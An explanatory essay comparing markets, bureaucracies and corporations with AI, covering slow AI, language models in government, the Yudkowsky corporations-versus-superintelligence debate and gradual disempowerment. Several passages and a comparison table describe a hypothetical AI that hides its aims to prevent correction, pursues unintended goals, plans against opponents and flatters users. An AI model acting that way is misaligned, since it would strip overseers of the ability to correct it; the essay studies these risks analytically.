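In *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, DeLong calls the older systems "slow AI". They include markets, governments, professions, corporations and ideologies. In DeLong's account, the Manhattan Project owed more to its network of laboratories, procurement offices and military commands than to individual genius. DeLong's other examples include the bureaucratic machinery of the Holocaust and the American army's use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam.

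In a 2025 lecture that Harvard Gazette covered, Glen Weyl said that superintelligence, in which he includes religions and cultures, has existed for thousands of years. Markets are only one example under this broad definition, and their age is little evidence of whether modern markets are safe. Farrell and Shalizi's date of about two centuries ago is more informative, because that is when systems that run on impersonal rules came to dominate people's lives.

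Weyl's main claim is that digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback they need to maintain homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within safe limits. His example of a better design is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers choose the information that matters most for each job. Workers who understand how their step fits into the whole can then suggest improvements. He also praised Polis, a tool used by Taiwan's government that sorts posts into clusters of opinion and shows users what the clusters have in common.

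These examples make it plausible that systems work better when people can correct them. But human participation did not stop DeLong's worst cases. Officials, clerks and railway workers took part in the Holocaust. The people a system harms need to be able to change it, and heeding Weyl's warning about separation doesn't ensure that they can.

### Language models inside a bureaucracy

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay examines in detail one interaction between AI and an older system, government bureaucracy. Some people expect AI to replace officials and carry out a leader's orders exactly. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, one of its authors asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American government, whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because human-level AI would arrive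 in 2026.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than follow orders. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to give the unemployed immediate help and stimulate the economy. No one can calculate the right trade-off between these goals without first deciding how much each matters, and that decision is political. An AI could recommend a compromise, but people who weigh the goals differently would still disagree.

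AI would also give officials new ways to mislead each other. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate them. If the leaders relied on a language model's reports instead, officials could fill the model's sources with flattering documents.

The essay's most general argument is that statistical models do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a city uses a language model to summarize 10,000 public comments about a bridge. Nearly all complain about the toll, but one, from an engineer, reports a crack. A summary could describe the other 9,999 comments accurately and leave out the crack, which nobody expected. A human official might miss it too, so the argument shows that AI will make mistakes, but not that it will make more than people do.

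Language models look more promising as translators between the branches of the American armed forces, which use the same words differently. Farrell and Shalizi think this would usually help, though it could hide cases in which the branches use a word differently because their work differs. Their "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy using AI will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope.

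### What the view assumes about AI

This view assumes that AI will go on processing what people produce, and that people will keep the means to reshape it. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes the first assumption explicit. It calls the usual discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived" and describes the models as a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, for instance, it connects the applicant with the people who wrote thousands of earlier letters.

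Shalizi put it more strongly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), writing that fearing an uncontrollable AI makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogs going feral. In his view, telling a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, and the model lacks goals even in the sense that a thermostat has one. His March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, still described generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis.

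His own blog post *On Shoggothim* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that AI fits so neatly into the family. It points out that the older systems "actually run on human beings", whereas a language model takes in things that human beings have made. A tax office stops if all its clerks refuse to work, but a trained model can keep running after everyone who wrote its training text has lost interest in it. This difference matters a great deal to the dependence view.

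### Agents that work for hours

Companies now also sell agents, which use language models to carry out tasks. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, defines a coding agent as software that acts as a "harness" for a language model and gives it tools. The harness sends the model a task, and the model outputs an action, such as running a program. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, and this repeats until the model signals that it has finished. By late 2026 some agents could run this way for hours without a person intervening.

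In Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell writes that models "speak only when prompted". That remains true of the model inside an agent, but the harness now supplies most of the prompts. Shalizi's remark about thermostats is harder to defend. A thermostat has a goal in his sense because it measures the temperature and acts to bring it closer to a setting. An agent does much the same when it tests a program, changes the code to fix the errors and tests it again. Even if the model has no goal by itself, the model and the harness together have one in this minimal sense.

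Agents also process a growing amount of material that people did not write. Underwood, in *The marionette theater of AI*, describes agents on social media that make plans and take notes so they can remember people, though they sometimes forget to. An agent reading its notes is working from its own earlier output. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, calls the spread of these systems the "agentic turn" and says it makes the task harder for critics of language models.

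In their May 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They do discuss existing agents, but mostly as tools for governments. They mention that DOGE's attempts to use them often went very badly, and cite research suggesting that models become less coherent as they reason for longer. Some agents complete hours of programming work, which suggests that this loss of coherence limits them less than the essay implies.

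The authors may still be right that these systems have no motives of their own. But in a 2010 post, Shalizi attributed an implacable drive to expand to markets, which have no motives either. On his own theory, a lack of motives does not make a system harmless. AI agents could be another of the monsters he and Farrell describe and still be much more dangerous than a card catalog.

The second assumption, that people can reshape AI, has some support in everyday use. In August 2026 Willison had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, make a game. It worked for 52 minutes and checked screenshots along the way, but failed to correct a bug that gave the raccoons huge black spheres. When Willison asked about the spheres and told it to fix them, it did. However, the mistake was easy to see and did no harm. If an agent spends 52 minutes making payments or changing other people's computer systems, a correction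 at the end may come too late.

In one respect people have more control over agents than over markets. An agent usually has an owner and runs on particular computers, so a court can order a company to switch it off. But DeLong concedes that the new systems, unlike the old ones, are fast, adaptive and "potentially" autonomous. Setting systems against each other worked partly because the older ones changed slowly enough for legislatures and regulators to respond. If regulators themselves come to rely on similar models, they may miss the same things as the companies they oversee. Farrell and Shalizi ask when the blind spots of AI and bureaucracy will reinforce each other, and they call for social scientists and computer scientists to study this together. In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, Farrell, Gopnik and Evans report that the Trump administration has instead slashed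 federal funding for the social and behavioral sciences.

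## The view that markets are not superintelligent in the sense that matters

The hopeful, alarmed and historical views all treat long experience with markets as evidence about AI. Skeptics think this evidence is weak because markets lack the features that make a superintelligent AI worrying. If they are right, the good and harm that markets have done should neither reassure nor frighten anyone about AI.

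People who hold this view object to arguments like the one in *We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post lists four reasons for thinking that AI might threaten human survival: it is superintelligent, it may improve itself exponentially, it is hard to align, and nobody understands how it works inside. According to the post, markets have all four qualities and humanity has survived them for centuries, so these qualities together can't be enough to make something a threat.

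This argument uses "superintelligent" and "self-improving" in different senses for markets and for AI, which weakens it. The post calls markets superintelligent because people produce more with them than they would unorganized, but a system could meet that standard without being able to outwit anyone. As evidence of self-improvement, the post cites the exponential growth of world output. But at 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, and much of the growth comes from extra people and better machines. People who worry about self-improving AI have in mind a system that redesigns its own thinking, then uses the improved thinking to redesign it again. Still, the post gives good reason to think its list is incomplete, and the skeptics' arguments suggest what is missing.

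### Likeness as evidence

The writer Ted Chiang argued in an essay for BuzzFeed that the real danger is capitalism, not AI. He compared an AI that turns everything into paperclips to a company that sacrifices everything to profit, and thought that Silicon Valley's capitalists had based their fears of AI on their own behavior. Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, agrees that companies and future AI systems are both non-human optimizers, and that both may have information about what people value without acting on it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. Alexander disagrees with Chiang about where the fear came from, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky raised it before the technology industry took it up. He also objects to inferring from the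 resemblance that fears about AI are absurd.

He compares this inference to an argument about fusion power. Stars and fusion power plants rely on the same physical process, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will therefore never build one. The sun's long stability is also weak evidence that a reactor would be safe, because gravity holds the sun together and a reactor needs some other method. A resemblance is good evidence only about features that follow from what the two things share. Markets and AI systems both optimize, so we can reasonably expect both to neglect whatever their measure of success leaves out. Whether either would resist correction depends on other features.

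Some readers replied that Chiang was mainly criticizing capitalism. The fusion comparison doesn't affect that criticism, since capitalism and AI could both be dangerous.

### Problems that one mind has to hold

In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky asks how well a company the size of Microsoft would have played the board game Go in 2010. It could have let its best player choose the moves, but the other employees could not have added much, so it would have lost to the world champion. Boeing, however, can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because they can work on the wings and the landing gear separately and then check that they fit together. A Go position is much harder to divide, because a stone in one corner can change the value of stones on the other side of the board.

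A group can still ask everyone for an idea and use the best one, but this helps less and less as the group grows. Suppose the quality of people's ideas for solving a problem is normally distributed, with an average of 100 and about two thirds of ideas between 90 and 110. The best of 100 ideas will then score about 125 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 132. If all eight billion people contributed, the best idea would score about 164. Even this is too generous, because it assumes that people think independently and that someone can tell which idea is best.

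The second assumption often fails for very good ideas. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a commentator thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A company playing Go by committee would probably have rejected the move even if an employee had suggested it.

Skeptics often cite a 1999 chess game to argue that a large group of people need not be superintelligent. Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading player, played against the World Team, a group of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who voted on each move over the internet. Four players aged 14 to 19 recommended moves, and voters could also argue on a bulletin board and consult chess programs. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months. Two years earlier, he had lost a match to a single computer, IBM's Deep Blue.

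Even so, the World Team played extremely well. Its tenth move had never been played in a recorded game, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Later analysis showed that the position after 50 moves was still a draw with perfect play. Few of the voters could have done nearly as well alone. In 1996, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet crowd.

Much of the credit probably belongs to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who combined the bulletin board's suggestions and refutations into one tree of possible moves. The voters took her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The group therefore did best when one person brought its analysis together, as the skeptics would expect. On the 54th move, the voters took her advice again and ended up in a losing position, although another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have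 kept the game drawn.

The game is only indirect evidence about markets, because voting is different from trading. People lost nothing by voting for a bad move, and a grandmaster's vote counted no more than a beginner's. If people had bet on the moves, those with good reason to be confident could have had more influence.

### How little a price carries

One reply to the LessWrong post grants that markets are mildly intelligent but illustrates their limits with an imagined market of fifteen housecats. The cats live behind walls and trade by dropping things down a chute when another cat pays enough treats. A cat's brain has about 10 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a human brain has about 150 trillion, so the fifteen cats together have as many as one person. They might gain from trade if one hunted and another explored, but they could never learn abstract mathematics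 as a person can. The reply attributes this to the chute, because trades carry far less information than the connections inside a single brain. Traders also have reasons to hide what they know from each other.

The example proves less than it seems to. A cat can't do any abstract mathematics, so the failure may be due more to the cats than to the chute. Fifteen people behind the walls might start sending each other notes. People in real markets also exchange drawings, contracts and gossip, and engineers within a company can talk to each other all day.

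The point about information is sound, though. Speech is slow, and people can't fully convey a half-formed intuition to a colleague. In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky argues that an AI could avoid this limit by growing into one very large mind instead of adding separate minds that have to explain themselves to each other. It could also run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, which no group of employees does.

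Hayek saw the small amount of information in a price as a strength. This works for a toy maker, who only has to decide whether to buy tin at $60. But someone trying to invent a substitute for tin needs to know what other users do with it and why earlier substitutes failed, and the price contains none of this.

### No goal and no plan

People who fear superintelligent AI usually imagine a system that wants something, understands that people might stop it, and could hide its aims until it was too strong to stop. If Hayek was right that a market order has no purposes of its own, it cannot plan such a deception. When a government bans a lacquer, pencil makers look for another, but the pencil trade as a whole has not been preparing for the ban.

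Companies are more like agents than markets are, since they have managers who make plans, and some have behaved very badly. Yudkowsky's example is the tobacco industry. But he points out that even a tobacco company consists of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. Their private interests also restrain them. If a company would gain from having a rival's chief executive killed, the employee who arranged the murder would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to other people. An AI with a single goal would have no conflict between its own interests and the plan's success. A company also has to deal with governments, the public and other companies, all made up of people at least as clever as its own, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might have no equals to restrain it.

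Although a market does not plan, the people in it can, and they may resist attempts to correct it. Suppose the ten firms on the river harmed only a town downstream, so that each saved 5 by dumping and lost nothing. A ban would cost them 50 in total, so together they would have reason to spend almost that much to stop it. But if a campaign against the ban cost 20, no firm would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. The same problem that keeps firms from cleaning up a river can therefore keep them from defending their right to pollute it. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem, and they often succeed in industries with a few large firms. The firms' resistance is limited by what they stand to lose and how well they cooperate.

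### Human speed

A company with a thousand chemists can test a thousand coatings at once, but it can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Yudkowsky concludes that companies have no basic speed advantage over their employees, because adding people doesn't make any of them think faster. This slowness makes companies easier for governments to regulate, since governments are also slow but don't have to be much faster than the companies.

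Yudkowsky thinks an AI's speed could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose the leading AI project is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and its system learns to think a thousand times as fast as a person. By the time the rival catches up, the system has done the equivalent of about 167 years of human thinking. But thinking isn't the only thing that takes time. If a coating has to survive five years of salt water, an AI may find a better test, but it can't replace the five years with thinking alone. The advantage would be greatest in work that involves little contact with the physical world, such as writing software or persuading people.

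Companies and AIs may also differ in how far they can improve themselves. A company can train its staff and buy them better tools, but it can't redesign their brains. An AI might be able to change how it thinks, and each improvement could make the next one easier to find. Yudkowsky adds that companies rarely use even the improvements available to them. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers.

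Human speed is the least secure of these differences, because markets already include machines. The trading programs in the Flash Crash of 2010 acted far faster than any person could, though the parts of a market that depend on human decisions are still slow.

### Prices that nobody can beat

Defenders of the comparison reply that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence in direct competition, a finding that AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports after a preliminary look at the evidence. It also describes human institutions as historical examples of people creating superhuman intelligences and trying to control them. On this view, institutions could teach us something about control even if an AI would be much more capable. Groups may also have an advantage over a single fast mind. *Superintelligence 5* notes that their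 members often bring different knowledge and approaches to a problem, whereas identical copies of an AI might all overlook the same thing.

Markets are most impressive at setting prices. Suppose a share sells for $40, and an analyst has good reason to think it is worth $50. She can profit by buying it, and if she buys enough, the price rises. Other people with useful information do the same until little profit is left. To beat the market regularly, the analyst would need to know something that other traders had not already acted on. Many highly paid professionals try to do this, but very few succeed.

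Yudkowsky accepts that the share prices of large companies are efficient in this sense, but he says the companies themselves are not, and that a company's share price often falls sharply after it does something stupid. Suppose the company in the example announces a foolish takeover and its shares fall from $40 to $34. The investors who sold have judged the plan more accurately than the executives who made it, but the plan still goes ahead unless the directors drop it or someone gains enough control to stop it. Investors can profit from correcting a wrong price just by trading, while someone who knows a better plan for the company has no equally simple way to put it into effect.

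Plans are also harder to judge than forecasts. A forecast of next year's sales can be checked when the year ends, and people who forecast badly lose money. But nobody can settle a bet on what the company would have earned under a plan it never tried. This may partly explain why, as Yudkowsky says, no one knows how to combine people's strategic skill the way prediction markets try to combine their forecasts.

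Markets are well suited to allocation because many small corrections add up. When the toy maker gives up a unit of tin, the outcome improves even if nobody understands the whole market. Strategies and inventions, by contrast, often work only when all their parts fit together, and half of a good plan may be worse than none. Markets encourage invention by rewarding successful inventors. Unlike committees, they also don't need anyone to recognize a good method in advance, because a firm that adopts one by luck can grow and its rivals can copy it. But this may take years and ruin many other firms, and a method that depends on several unfamiliar parts is unlikely to arise by luck.

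A market can be superhuman at allocating resources while its strategies are no better than those of the people in it. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles about AI risk, says that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense", and this seems true of markets too.

### The differences side by side

The AI in the table is hypothetical. It is roughly the system Yudkowsky has in mind, and no one knows whether the first superintelligent AI will resemble it.

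| | Market economy | Hypothetical superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Far better than any person at production and allocation, but not at problems that one mind has to hold | Far better than any person at most intellectual tasks |
| Speed | Some trading is automatic, but most decisions take place at human speed | Could think and act faster than people can respond |
| Unity of goal | Has no goal of its own, and its participants have conflicting ones | Could pursue one goal consistently, perhaps one that nobody intended |
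| Planning | Firms and households plan for themselves, and nobody plans for the whole | Could make long plans that take its opponents into account |
| Ability to resist correction | Participants evade rules and lobby against them, and people suffer if trade stops | Could foresee a correction and prevent it, for example by hiding its aims |
| Need for people | Now relies on them as workers, customers and owners | Might not need them once machines can build and repair machines |

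In most rows of the table, the AI looks harder to control than a market, so the differences weaken the case for comfort more than the case for alarm. The danger from an AI with a plan still needs a separate argument, though alarmed writers may think the table helps them, since people who struggle to control a system without a plan should expect more trouble with one that has a plan. People struggle to control markets largely because they depend on trade and compete with each other, and neither problem shows that an opponent with a plan would defeat them.

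The alarmed reading depends mainly on the row about resisting correction. It doesn't require markets to have a unified goal, because selection among firms can produce harm that nobody intended. Hopeful writers use the breadth row to support their claim that something superhuman already serves people. They also hope that AI systems will resemble markets in the rows on goals and correction, with many systems under different owners keeping each other in check. They could accept everything in the AI column and treat it as a reason not to build a singleton.

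Farrell and Shalizi would dispute the AI column, particularly the rows on goals and planning, because they see large models as ways of organizing what people have written. Their objection is harder to maintain for planning than for goals when AI agents carry out long tasks, since an agent can plan work that someone else has chosen.

The skeptics' case rests on the rows for speed, goals and planning. Their case would be weaker if advanced AI arrived as many limited systems, each doing a small job and trading with the others, because the result would look much more like a market. The dependence view rests only on the last row. Even if AI systems never formed a common goal or a plan against anyone, people could lose much of their influence over a market that no longer depended on them.

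## The view that markets serve people only while they depend on them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses a cup of coffee to explain why market economies serve people fairly well. The buyer relies on farmers, truck drivers and baristas, most of whom work for the money, and she can pay them because somebody pays her for her own work. People do most of the work, so they receive most of the income and do most of the buying. If machines did the work instead, firms would have much less reason to pay people, and people without money have little effect on what firms produce.

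**Gradual disempowerment** is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and state as AI replaces people in running them. It doesn't require an AI that seeks power or plans against anyone. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it could happen even if each AI system did exactly the job its owner gave it.

They support their account of today's economy with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the country produces. Labor receives about 60 percent, a share they call remarkably stable for over a century. That is probably too strong. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a paper on the economic effects of rapid AI adoption, cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics index in which labor's share has fallen about 19 percent since its peak in 1960. The fall is proportional, so a share that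 began at 65 percent would now be about 53 percent. If labor's share fell while consumer spending stayed near 70 percent, households were probably paying for more of it from sources other than wages, such as dividends and government benefits, or by saving less.

### Deliberate and unintended steering

People sometimes steer an economy deliberately by boycotting a company, going on strike, paying extra for goods that match their values, or refusing to work in an industry they think is harmful. Kulveit and colleagues call this explicit steering. They think implicit steering, the effect of ordinary working and shopping by people with no wider purpose in mind, matters much more. A commuter who buys coffee every morning isn't trying to influence farming, but millions of such purchases keep land planted with coffee. People easily overlook this influence because nobody has ever seen a large economy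 without it.

AI could weaken both kinds of steering. An industry that has trouble hiring people because of the harm it does could use AI systems that don't object. A strike costs an employer little if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott costs little if the boycotters account for a small part of sales. Implicit steering could fade without any dispute, as firms came to earn more by supplying other firms' machines than by supplying households.

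Dependence on people has never guaranteed that they are treated well. Plantation owners relied on enslaved workers for most of their income yet treated them brutally, because the workers could not leave. Kulveit and colleagues grant that markets have no built-in ethics and still support human trafficking. But they argue that dependence limits how badly people can be treated, since societies that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. To get much more than the bare minimum, people also need the freedom to withhold their work and their money.

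### Earlier versions of the argument

Scott Alexander describes an extreme case in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time. In the end, robots make batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other robots, and the money comes from banks that lend only to increase their own value. Each replacement makes sense for a company seeking profit, but the resulting system no longer benefits anyone.

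Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020) listed the economic displacement of people among the social conditions that could make an AI catastrophe more likely. In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch imagined a "production web" of companies that automate their management and trade more and more with each other. People eventually realize that the companies are using up things that humans need and machines do not, such as drinking water and oxygen. By then, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

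Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which extends the argument to culture and the state. The state matters here because people would naturally ask the government to fix a failing market, and it might not do so if it also came to depend less on them.

### Why firms would replace people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do both, which would leave displaced workers with few kinds of mental work to move into.

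They expect competition to push firms toward AI even if managers have doubts. A company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers it runs on, whereas a new accountant needs years of training. Companies that employ people also have to follow rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes, and few comparable rules apply to AI. Expectations could speed up the change. If students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer of them will study it, and firms that can't find accountants will have another reason to automate.

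This is a competitive trap like the one on the river. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all the savings, but other firms bear most of the lost sales because those workers were their customers.

Wages could also be a misleading warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because the remaining human work becomes more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. If wages followed this path, many people would be better paid than ever shortly before their labor lost most of its value.

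### Following the income

A simple economy with 100 units of income shows how much depends on who owns the machines. At first, 60 units go to workers as wages and 40 go to owners of capital (land, buildings, machines and shares). People spend all of it. AI then reduces wages to 5 units, and capital earns the other 95.

| | Wages | Capital income that people receive and spend | Income that AI-run firms keep and reinvest | Human demand |
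|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| After, if people own the machines and spend the income | 5 | 95 | 0 | 100 |
| After, if AI-run firms keep most of the income | 5 | 15 | 80 | 20 |

Wages are 5 in both of the last two rows, but human demand is 100 in one and 20 in the other. A collapse in wages therefore turns an economy away from human wants only if there is also a change in who receives the income from capital or who decides how to spend it.

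The total doesn't show how people share the income. If one person received 90 of the 95 units in the second row, everyone else would have 10 units between them. Human demand would still be 100, so the market would still serve human wants, but it would mostly serve the wants of one person.

The last row also needs careful interpretation, because firms keep and reinvest profits today without anyone losing influence. A coffee company that builds a new roastery expects to sell more coffee to people, and its shareholders can eventually claim the profits. The 80 units are lost to people only if no person can ever claim or direct them. Standard economic statistics would count the 80 units as capital income whether or not people could claim or direct them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labor and capital, as well as how much AI systems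 spend without supervision.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be as rich as they are now or richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even their basic needs.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how the relative kind could come about even if AI systems respected human property. People and AI systems would each build up capital, but the AI systems' capital would grow faster, and the human share of the economy would gradually vanish. Suppose people start with 100 units of income and AI-run firms with 1. Human income grows by 2 percent a year, while the firms reinvest everything and their income grows by 15 percent. After 50 years, people have about 269 units and the firms about 1,084. People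 earn more than two and a half times as much as before, but their share of total income has fallen from 99 percent to 20 percent.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that most of the economy might end up building computers to perform calculations that nobody wants, which they call an enormous loss of human potential. Whether this is a disaster depends partly on what people could have done with those resources. Someone who cares mainly about having a comfortable life might accept it.

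Absolute disempowerment could follow if machines competed with people for land, energy and raw materials. In the example, if food and housing became four times as expensive, 269 units would buy about a third less of them than 100 units did before. Other things might remain very cheap. Kulveit and colleagues mention virtual worlds full of AI characters, which might be easier to afford than a house.

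They also suggest that markets might stop producing things people need if human customers accounted for too little of total spending. This part of the argument is weaker, because a small share of a huge economy can still be a lot of money, and firms today make yachts for a tiny number of buyers. If people could pay what it cost to grow their food, someone would probably grow it. The danger is that those costs could rise, for example if a data center could pay more for farmland than people could pay for the crops.

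### Whether wages would collapse

Goldstein and Salib think that predictions of economic irrelevance give too little attention to how wages are set. If AI makes most goods very cheaply but people still want human nurses, a growing share of spending may go to nursing, and nurses' pay may rise. Some customers may also prefer human work for its own sake and spend more on it as they get richer.

Comparative advantage could also keep wages up even if AI were better at everything, as long as computers were scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can either do an hour of a bookkeeper's work or produce $500 worth of medical research. A firm that needs both would gain by paying a human bookkeeper up to $500 an hour and using the computer for research. Once computers become so plentiful that an extra hour of research is worth only $2, the firm will pay the bookkeeper no more than $2.

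Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that wages could rise or fall. They add that very capable AI systems might not hire people at any wage, because explaining a task to a person could take more effort than doing it. They also note that the usual gains from trade can reverse if AI is limited by resources that people need to stay alive. For example, an electricity shortage that makes people worth hiring could also make it hard for them to heat their homes.

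Restrepo (2025), an economist's analysis of the long run, finds that wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, while labor's share of GDP falls toward zero. Both can happen because the economy keeps growing. If total wages stayed at 60 units while the economy grew from 100 to 1,200, labor's share would fall from 60 percent to 5 percent even though no worker had taken a pay cut. Good wages would therefore protect people from absolute disempowerment but not from relative disempowerment.

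Kulveit answered this sort of analysis in his February 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what human minds can. He argues that economists studying its effects usually change a few numbers in their models and assume the basic structure of the economy will stay the same. He concludes that most of their work on the subject is "irrelevant or actively misleading". The criticism is reasonable, since a model that takes property rights for granted can't show whether people will keep their property. It also applies to predictions of disempowerment, which rely on equally untested assumptions about how firms, voters and governments will behave.

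### Whether AI systems would own anything

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes responding to the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but questions how the income would go to anyone other than humans. In most countries, the owners of machines are people, companies that belong to people, or governments. These owners receive all the income if AI systems don't earn wages. If the systems do earn wages, competition from newly made copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. A government could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

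The notes also express doubt that competition would force anyone to give capital away. An owner who reviews every decision may lose to a rival who lets an AI manage the business, but that rival can still own the business and collect the profits. This is a strong objection because competition may well force owners to give up control of daily decisions without forcing them to give up the income, and *Gradual Disempowerment* tends to treat the two together.

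The same distinction appears in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal to have AI agents operate through corporations. A human could own such a corporation, and would have little reason to let an AI spend the corporation's money on the AI's own goals. The proposal's response to worries about disempowerment is that the income from automated work has to go somewhere, and that some of the remedies will be political.

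A formal owner can still lose real influence. A shareholder who doesn't understand a company run by AI has to trust its reports, perhaps with help from another AI. Customers may let AI systems choose what they buy. If those systems represent people's preferences slightly inaccurately, measured human demand could stay the same while the spending gradually moved away from what people wanted.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people might give up their share of the economy without anyone seizing it. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and firms that let their systems pursue odd goals some of the time do better than the rest. People adopt beliefs that justify this, perhaps that an AI has a right to spend resources on paperclips if it likes them. They also prefer AI systems that flatter them to ones that warn them. A minority invests carefully and keeps some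 control, but its share of the economy shrinks.

The notes describe this scenario as possible but not very likely. The most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment, they argue, probably either leave power with a small number of people or depend on AI systems that don't do what people want. The notes put the loss of all human power, with AI otherwise working as intended, at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. No data supports this guess, but the argument for it is sensible. If a few dozen people controlled the leading companies and governments, and had truthful AI advisers to warn them, they would have strong reasons to keep their power and few others to coordinate with.

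This might not be very reassuring to someone who owns no shares. For most people, losing influence to a few dozen other people could be about as bad as losing it to machines, but it would be a different problem with different remedies, such as spreading ownership more widely.

Ownership is also, in one respect, a less secure source of income than work. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can lose all her income if a court stops recognizing her claim to the shares. As wages fell, people would rely more on the governments that enforce property rights.

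### Redistribution and the comparison with oil states

Goldstein and Salib argue that voters would not let themselves starve. If AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would want redistribution, not just a poor minority. A government could tax the income from AI and give people whatever share of it voters chose. In the last row of the table, a 50 percent tax on the 80 units would raise human demand from 20 to 60. People would then remain the main customers, and firms would keep producing what people wanted even if machines did almost all the work.

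Kulveit and colleagues respond that this shifts the burden onto the state. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and cooperative. If it instead taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people lose their economic leverage over the government while depending on it for their income.

Their evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. People who pay little tax tend to demand less say in politics, and the rulers can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. The Gulf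 monarchies have generally given their citizens generous benefits but little political power, so their example is better evidence that people could lose their influence than that they would go hungry.

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison fails because the economic theory of rentier states concerns external rents, meaning income from abroad that doesn't depend on production by the country's own people. In a typical Gulf oil state, the government owns the oil, and a small number of workers extract it for sale to foreigners. In a country with privately owned AI, the government would instead have to collect taxes from the owners. If many citizens owned AI systems, they could refuse to pay or threaten to shut them down, much as workers can go on strike.

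This is persuasive if ownership is widespread. If five companies own nearly all the AI, the government needs the cooperation of only those five. Goldstein and Salib recognize that much depends on whether the AI is owned by the government, a few competing firms, the public at large, or the AI systems themselves, and they complain that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about this. They hope that redistribution will spread ownership, since people who receive enough money can buy shares in AI. But someone has to decide to redistribute before ownership has spread.

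They also cite Norway, which has a great deal of oil and a government that still responds to its citizens. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a large income from natural resources. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Its example therefore doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' labor.

### Whether votes would be enough

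If AI ownership were concentrated, Goldstein and Salib would rely on elections. They use selectorate theory, which explains what leaders do by how many supporters they need to stay in power. For example, a leader with 100 units to spend in a country of 100 people can hand out cash to her supporters or build a road worth 3 units to every citizen. If she needs only ten supporters, she can give each of them 10 units, which they will prefer to the road. If she needs 51, each would get less than 2 units in cash, so the road is the better way to keep their support.

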